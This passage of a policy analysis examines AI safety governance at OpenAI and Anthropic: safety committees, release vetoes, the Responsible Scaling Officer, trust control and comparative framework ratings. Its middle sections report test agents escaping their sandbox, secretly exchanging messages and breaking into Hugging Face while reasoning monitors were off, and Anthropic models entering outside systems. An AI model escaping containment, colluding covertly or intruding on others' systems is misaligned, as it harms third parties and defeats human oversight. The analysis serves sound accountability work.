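Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 gave the committee an unusually outspoken expert. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would withdraw from all of the center's model evaluations and any other work there related to OpenAI. His withdrawal reduces one conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with model evaluations, and very few people know as much about the subject.

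He is a non-voting observer at the company, according to the foundation's announcement, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. His lack of a vote at the company matters less than it seems, because the committee that can halt a release belongs to the foundation, where he can vote.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he believes AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without human help, and could then improve so quickly that people permanently lose control of them. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He believes the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.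 He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

A chief executive who wanted a compliant director would be unlikely to choose someone who had just published those numbers. Christiano also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. He evidently foresaw that people might treat his presence as proof that the company was safe.

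*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, called the appointment a public relations move. The appointment came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and about six weeks before the company's deadline for naming a second foundation-only director. That timing is equally consistent with public relations and a sincere wish for more expertise. The appointment is better judged by how often he and Kolter prevail over the directors who sit on both boards than by the motive behind it. Like any safety director, he will also have to approve some releases for his objections to be taken seriously.

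### How a decision reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's written policy on severe risks. Under it, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group examines what a model can do and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, in practice Altman or his delegate, then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the safety committee oversees the decision.

If the advisory group wanted three more weeks of tests and Altman decided to go ahead without them, the committee could stop the release. It could also stop a model that both of them had approved, since it doesn't have to show that the model exceeded a limit. This is stronger than the power to delay a release by ten days, because the committee can apparently hold the model back until it is satisfied.

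The committee's review depends on the steps before it. If the advisory group overlooks a danger, the committee may receive a reassuring file. The incident Murati described suggests that staff may also skip a review because the chief executive tells them the lawyers have approved doing so. Committee members would notice this only if they had their own list of models awaiting release or regularly spoke to the staff who do the reviews.

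OpenAI has also not updated its framework to reflect its agreements with the states. The last update was in April 2025, six months before the restructuring, so the framework does not mention the committee's power to stop a release, according to Not For Private Gain. An employee who read only the framework could conclude that the leadership had the final word. Public documents do not show exactly what the committee may veto. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right or the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, and it has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

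### The two delays

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", Lopatto and Field (2026) reported. On many other occasions, according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee asked for more data before its final review, and waiting for the answers delayed the model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

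No other evidence comes as close to showing that directors with formal power can slow a frontier developer. Kolter's account, given under oath, suggests that the committee reviews models before release instead of only reading reports afterwards. The informal delays may be the more important finding. Managers have a strong incentive to answer questions from a committee that can refuse approval, so the committee can often get what it needs without an open confrontation. A safety director who could only advise would have much less leverage when asking the same questions.

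The published passages of Kolter's testimony give little evidence of whether the delays made anyone safer. He named no models in them and did not say how long the delays lasted or what changed in the meantime. A three-day wait for staff to finish a document would count the same as two months spent repairing a dangerous flaw. He was also describing his own committee, as a director of an organisation that was defending itself in court. Managers may not have pushed back because they respected the committee, or because it had never asked for anything they would have opposed.

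### The Hugging Face intrusion

The failure that most damaged OpenAI's reputation in 2026 happened during a test and did not involve a release. In July, AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, according to Not For Private Gain.

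OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the evaluations. The agents had been exchanging messages since 12 May, which one team noticed but did not understand the significance of. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the weakness and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, a little over a week before Hugging Face disclosed the incident.

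Even a part-time director would have had time to act between 27 June and 7 July. The committee could have met, questioned the responders and asked for the tests to remain suspended. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of these events. The company has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. If managers did not tell the committee, it lacked the information it needed to act. If they did and it let the tests continue, its members either missed the danger or judged it acceptable, and more legal power would not have helped.

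It is also unclear whether the committee could have ordered the tests to stop. Its authority covers the safety of both "model development and deployment", and restarting a risky evaluation looks very much like an action related to safety, in which case its approval right would have applied. But the agreements' only explicit example is halting a release, and a company that wanted to keep its board out of day-to-day research could interpret the rest narrowly. A law on safety directors should therefore mention tests and internal use explicitly.

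OpenAI's account suggests that its controls were stronger for released models than for those in the laboratory. Based on retrospective tests, the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). It also acknowledged that it had not been running its software for monitoring a model's written reasoning on these evaluations. So the committee could have carefully reviewed every release and still left the more dangerous activity in the laboratory unsupervised.

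### The pauses and the two Astra models

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including work on a forthcoming model, Astra, while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its systems. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Many training and testing jobs remained on hold at that point until they met stricter security rules. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

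Management appears to have made these decisions, under pressure from a public scandal. OpenAI said its response to Astra's abilities followed its existing framework, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level. Not For Private Gain, which looked for evidence of the committee's work, credits the pauses to the company and doesn't mention the committee playing a part. The committee may have influenced the decisions by pushing for the pauses in private, or because managers expected it to, but neither is documented.

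OpenAI now relies on staff to handle emergencies during training. When its monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. That is too little time for a director to sensibly take part in the decision. The committee could instead approve the 30-minute rule, ask for a list of every alert, and find out why a team had let a flagged job continue.

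In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later, the company released it as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also restricted access to the model's most powerful hacking functions and acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

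The committee would normally have reviewed such a release, and its approval right suggests that it at least did not object. It is unknown whether the committee asked for the restrictions, accepted what managers proposed or argued for a longer wait. It also had no detailed standard to apply. The framework was supposed to specify safeguards for critical models before OpenAI had one, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company designated Astra as critical without updating the framework. OpenAI had promised an update in August. Without limits set in advance, directors have to judge a finished and very valuable product when blocking it would cost the company the most.

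A more encouraging sign came in late September, when OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026)). Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, but he may not have been the reason for the decision. CBS News attributes it to OpenAI, and management had its own reasons to be careful, since the company had just been through the Hugging Face scandal and regulators and politicians were watching it closely.

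Governments can slow a release without involving the board. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of an earlier model over security concerns, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. Outsiders who see only that a launch was late cannot tell whether a director, a manager or a government official delayed it.

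| Event | Documented cause or decision-maker | Documented part of the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Two delayed models, dates unknown | The committee | Formally requested both delays, according to Kolter |
| Tests continued before the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's staff | None before the attack; OpenAI said it would oversee the investigation |
| Training pauses after the attack | OpenAI, responding to the attack and to Astra's abilities | None |
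| Release of GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions | OpenAI | None, although it normally reviews models before release |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, citing safety | None |

The only interventions anyone can trace to the committee are therefore the ones its chair described in court, and the public might not know about those either if Musk had not sued. Such secrecy is normal for a board, and some of it keeps dangerous technical details from getting out. But it also means that even the best existing example of the power to stop a release provides little evidence about how well that power works.

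### Staff and outside scrutiny

The committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. The foundation has hired people to run its charitable grants, but Not For Private Gain found no announcement of anyone employed to help oversee the company. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company whose decisions he has to judge. Two or three analysts who answered only to the committee might have read the June incident reports and asked why the tests were continuing.

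At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor replied that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That was a reasonable answer to a question about research, but an odd description of the nonprofit, since its committee can overrule the company on safety. If other directors think the same way, the committee may have to fight for attention and resources as well as for particular delays.

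Since July, outsiders have been asking questions that the committee could have asked in June. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and in October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Investigators can compel answers, so they may be able to establish whether the warnings reached Kolter.

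OpenAI could already publish much of what its safety committee does. The California agreement requires the company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked that the first report disclose when the committee delayed a model, how the committee learned about incidents and what resources it has. A law on safety directors could require the same disclosures, with dangerous technical details removed. Other companies could then see which objections had led to safer releases, and legislators could judge whether to strengthen the director's role or try another approach.

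## Anthropic and other AI developers

Anthropic divides responsibility for safety differently from OpenAI. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decides with the chief executive whether a model is safe enough to release, and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the directors. The last publicly identified officer knows the models well, but he also helps run the work he has to judge. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they influence it mainly by choosing directors. Most other developers' written safety policies do not describe a comparable officer.

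### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, makes "a designated member of staff" responsible for carrying it out. The post is therefore a named safety officer rather than a safety director. The officer approves decisions to develop and release models, proposes changes to the policy and interprets it where it is unclear. The officer also reviews major contracts, monitors whether safety work has enough resources and handles reports of possible violations.

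Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report on the company's models, and other staff look for gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the analysis is adequate and what the company may develop or release as a result. The board and the trust normally receive the report, the staff's comments and the decision only afterwards.

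This wording suggests that the chief executive and the officer must both agree, which would give the officer a veto. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for legislators gave the responsible officer no stated power over releases, so the company has given its own officer more authority than it asked the law to require. But the policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, whom the officer reports to, or who can remove him. If the chief executive can replace the officer, he could get around a veto by appointing someone willing to approve the model.

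Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, replaced another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as officer when the company revised its policy in 2024, according to *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*. The current policy does not name the officer, so Kaplan may no longer hold the post. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes him as the chief science officer, who guides the company's long-term research and helps oversee development of its main models.

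If Kaplan is still the officer, he is in much the same position as the chief scientist who oversees her own work. He also has a large financial interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists him as holding about 242 million shares at the end of September 2026. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces his personal gain from a fast release but leaves him a fortune that depends on the company's success.

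His position does have the advantage of high standing. Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks suggests that risk officers matter more when they have it, and few employees could have more than a co-founder who leads the science. Pairing him with an independent safety director would keep that advantage.

The policy includes some protection against a bad officer. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive reports must not answer to the officer. If a report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, whether or not Anthropic has confirmed them. This is better than the arrangement at Boeing, where an employee's concern might never get past a manager, but it still depends on Anthropic's staff trusting the system enough to use it.

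### What changed in version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other developers did. Version 3 separates the steps that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations that it says it cannot follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

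Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. The most important is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. A revision in April added that the company might consider pausing in other cases.

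The change makes the officer's job harder and his decisions harder to check. Under the earlier versions, he mainly had to decide whether the safeguards met a standard the company had set beforehand. Now he and the chief executive also have to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks. If he objects, he may have no failed test to cite and may have to tell the chief executive that he weighs the benefits differently.

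In return, outsiders get more information. The Risk Reports have to explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, and a published Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals against which the company will grade its own progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes these documents as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. GovAI thinks it is better to admit to constraints than to retain commitments the company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

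Under Version 3, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic believes that AI poses a high risk industry-wide and justifies going ahead largely because its own models add little to that risk. At Northmere, the invented company, the chief executive wanted to release a model with weak filters partly because a rival was about to launch a similar one. Under Anthropic's rule, he would need the board's approval if this argument played a major part in the decision. If he relied instead on his other argument, that the testers who got past the filters were unusually skilled, he and the officer could decide without the board.

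The policy does not specify who judges whether an argument has played "a major role". The chief executive and the officer probably would, since they approve the report first. The approval rule applies to the periodic report rather than to each release. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, but the policy does not clearly extend the approval rule to this analysis. The board could therefore approve a report in March and hold no formal vote on a stronger model released in May.

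Anthropic had already removed one of the directors' tasks in the 2024 revision, when it decided that the board could not practically approve safety tests in advance because the best tests changed so often. That is a reasonable objection to making part-time directors approve technical details, but they could still approve the general standard of proof and ask afterwards why the company had changed a test, which would take much less of their time.

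Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or if the trust requests a review. Reviewers can see a nearly complete version of the report. The company asks them to comment within 30 days but does not promise to wait for their comments before acting, so a reviewer might find a serious mistake after the model is in use. A safety director who could delay a release for ten days would give reviewers at least part of the time they need.

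The policy is also voluntary. Anthropic complies with California's SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its published framework, and New York's law will do the same. Unless the compliance framework repeats the officer's duties, Anthropic could probably ignore his refusal to approve a model and break neither law.

### The trust and the founders

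Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because its status as a public benefit corporation does not make its directors directly accountable to the public. The trust holds a special share with no financial value and can appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

*Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reports that the trustees have no equity in Anthropic and are paid only for their time. A safety director who received a fixed cash fee and no shares would work on similar terms. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (quoted in Stokel-Walker).

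The trust should have five members but had four in October 2026. They were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

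A trustee who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even if he owns no shares. Cuéllar's move does not show that he was too lenient as a trustee, but a law could limit this incentive by requiring a safety director to wait two or three years after leaving the board before taking a job at the same developer.

None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was a trustee in 2023. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, the commentator thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That is a fair description, but such a body may suit the trust's main job of choosing good directors. This requires sound judgment of people at least as much as knowledge of AI, as long as somebody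 on the board can follow the technical arguments.

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Under its prospectus, investors can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The seven founders hold this share through Founder LLC, where each has one vote and the majority decides, so any four of them can outvote all the public shareholders on these matters.

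| Who holds the power | What they can decide |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appointment and removal of four of the seven directors; outside review of a Risk Report |
| Founders, through one Class F share | Election of the other three directors and most other shareholder votes |
| Public shareholders | Little if the founders oppose them, since they have at most 49.9% of general votes |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company can develop or release |

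The founders' control makes it harder for investors to demand a faster release by voting out the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warned investors that serving its public purpose might mean delaying or abandoning opportunities. But the arrangement does not remove financial pressure, because the founders and many employees own shares. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

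The trust's majority on the board is narrow. Suppose that the three directors elected by the founders all want to release a model, and that each of the trust's four directors would independently support a delay with probability 0.8. The delay needs all four votes, so its chance of passing is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the trust could appoint five of the seven directors, only four of those five would have to agree, and the chance would be 74%. The founders' directors may well favour a delay themselves, but if they don't, one trust-appointed director who gives in is enough to block it.

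The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. According to thezvi, they can do this by voting with the employees, who hold another special class of shares. This could be useful if the trustees behaved irresponsibly, but it also means the trust's power depends on the people it is supposed to restrain. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the trust will have much more influence.

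The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit found no such power in the new prospectus. The trust chose only one of five directors in 2023, but it can now appoint a majority, so it could replace the directors it appointed with people prepared to dismiss him. That would take time and probably cause a crisis, which makes it a poor way to settle a disagreement about a model due for release next week. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic consulted about the trust, told TheWrap that a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic too.

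### The board's safety committee

Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which describes the company's prospectus. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment to the board gave appointees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust a majority.

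Narasimhan's job has given him experience deciding whether dangerous products are ready for the public. But he also runs a very large company, and neither of the committee's two members has built his career in AI. Because the committee is so small, it is fairly clear who is responsible, which is part of what supporters want from a single safety director. The Standard does not describe any power to delay a model.

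Anthropic's policy is consistent with Frazier's impression that the prospectus does not require release decisions to go to the board. The directors could still use their authority over the managers. But to stop a release, the committee would have to learn of it in time and then persuade either the managers or a majority of the board.

The rest of the board is not especially independent of the founders. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and the sister of its chief executive. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange, so the committee that nominates its directors doesn't have to be fully independent. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. If a law required independent directors to nominate the safety director, she could not take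 part in the nomination.

### What the officer and the trust have changed

The trust has changed who sits on the board, and Narasimhan, one of its appointees, now has a specific responsibility for safety. The trust also gained powers over safety information in April 2026, when Anthropic allowed it to request an outside review and required that it approve the reviewers. Kahn reports that the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, particularly about AI's risks. It is much harder to tell whether their advice has ever changed a decision.

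Anthropic has held back at least one model. Stan mentions that it did so after the model escaped its test environment, but does not say who decided. The officer may have insisted on it, the chief executive may have wanted it anyway, or the trust may have encouraged them both. No one at Anthropic is known to have given testimony like Zico Kolter's, that his committee at OpenAI formally requested two delays.

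In 2026 Anthropic also disclosed that its models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. A release veto would not have prevented this, because the danger arose before anyone proposed a release. The officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", which could include whether to run a risky test, but the policy leaves him to decide which decisions are relevant.

Anthropic's rules for telling its board about failures in safety testing are too narrow. The company must promptly inform the board when a confirmed violation of its safety policy creates a material safety risk. This duty would not apply if staff set up a test badly without violating the policy. A safety director should therefore have a right to prompt news of serious incidents, whether or not managers think somebody has broken a rule.

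Anthropic's later reports and reviews may show how it responded. Each Risk Report must describe important changes in the company's safety practices. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer does not assess whether the resulting decisions were good, so it could confirm that the officer had signed every form but miss that he had approved a reckless test.

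Employees provide another check. Anthropic originally planned to give complete Risk Reports to all its regular staff, but since July 2026 the minimum has been 200 people, about 4% of the roughly 5,300 employees it had in September. Anthropic attributed the change to its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The other regular staff get a version with as little removed as possible. The change may prevent leaks, but it also reduces the number of people who could notice that a report had left out a bad result.

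### How researchers rated the developers' policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* allows a rough comparison of Anthropic's arrangements with those of other companies. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, assessed the frameworks that 12 developers had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who oversees the work.

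The researchers took most of the criteria from a model that Campos and colleagues had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Many of the criteria also matched practices that had broad support in a 2023 survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues, although agreement among experts is not evidence that a practice reduces risk.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score | 34% (Anthropic) |
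| Lowest overall score | 8% (Cohere) |
| Median overall score | 18% |
| Median score for risk governance | 20% |
| Median score for having an executive risk officer | 0% |
| Anthropic's score for having an executive risk officer | 75% |
| Companies scoring 0% on internal audit | 7 of 12 |

Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for an executive risk officer, because they mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. Only Anthropic scored higher. Most of the frameworks also gave boards and internal auditors little or no role.

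The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on risk governance. The gap between the best practices and the typical company was wider for governance than for any other part of the assessment. A law could therefore raise standards considerably by requiring arrangements that at least one developer has already promised.

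These scores rate companies' documents, and their conduct could be quite different from what they say. OpenAI's framework understates the company's formal controls because it omits the safety committee's power to stop a release. Anthropic's high score for its officer overstates its controls, because the company could still give a well-described post to someone who also oversees model development. The researchers warn that they assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involved some subjective judgment.

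Anthropic's score also predates version 3 of its policy. The company's board committee and the trust's new powers might now raise its governance score, while its weaker promise to pause might lower its score elsewhere. The researchers criticised other companies for measuring their risks against those of competitors, since companies could then all lower their standards together. Version 3 also relies partly on such comparisons, but it requires the board and the trust to approve the argument.

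The wording of the companies' frameworks would give a safety director little to enforce. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, so a director could not show that a company broke its word if it briefly considered a pause and then continued. They also often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

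### Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Chinese developers

Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, with its promise of a board committee, but Microsoft did not.

| Developer | Executive risk officer in its 2025 framework | Board committee on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No detailed role | Promised under the accord |
| Meta | No detailed role | Promised under the accord |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | No detailed role | Promised under the accord |
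| Microsoft | A similar role, without detail | No promise under the accord |

The table covers only written commitments, so any of these companies may have a capable safety executive whom its framework does not mention. A regulator could easily find out by asking each company to name that person and explain whether he or she could stop a release. Without such a requirement, outsiders have to guess from job titles whether a vice-president for safety can veto a release or only give advice.

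xAI raises the same problem as Google DeepMind, because the board that can overrule its managers is that of its parent company, SpaceX, which also oversees rockets and satellites. SpaceX's directors might know a great deal about engineering accidents, which would be useful, but they would have limited time for AI. A law could deal with this by requiring the parent company to set aside a minimum amount of board time for AI safety, or by appointing the safety director to both boards.

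Control by one person is a more serious obstacle. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic, where seven founders share control, with SpaceX, whose share listing concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk. A safety director at SpaceX who opposed Musk would probably need legal protection from dismissal to stay on the board for long. At Anthropic, she would at least have to lose the support of several people before being removed.

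Meta's experience shows that shareholders may achieve little by raising safety concerns themselves. For years, the company resisted activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, according to The Straits Times. The activists could not elect a director over Mark Zuckerberg's objection because he held voting control.

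None of the 12 frameworks in the 2025 ratings came from a Chinese developer, and no Chinese company signed the accord. This makes it hard to compare who is responsible for safety at, for example, DeepSeek and at American companies. It also weakens Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety measures, which applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models have good ones. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to judge this. If safety directors had to publish what they had reviewed and which releases they had delayed, companies would have better evidence about their rivals, and a developer would find it harder to justify a hasty release by assuming that everyone else was careless.
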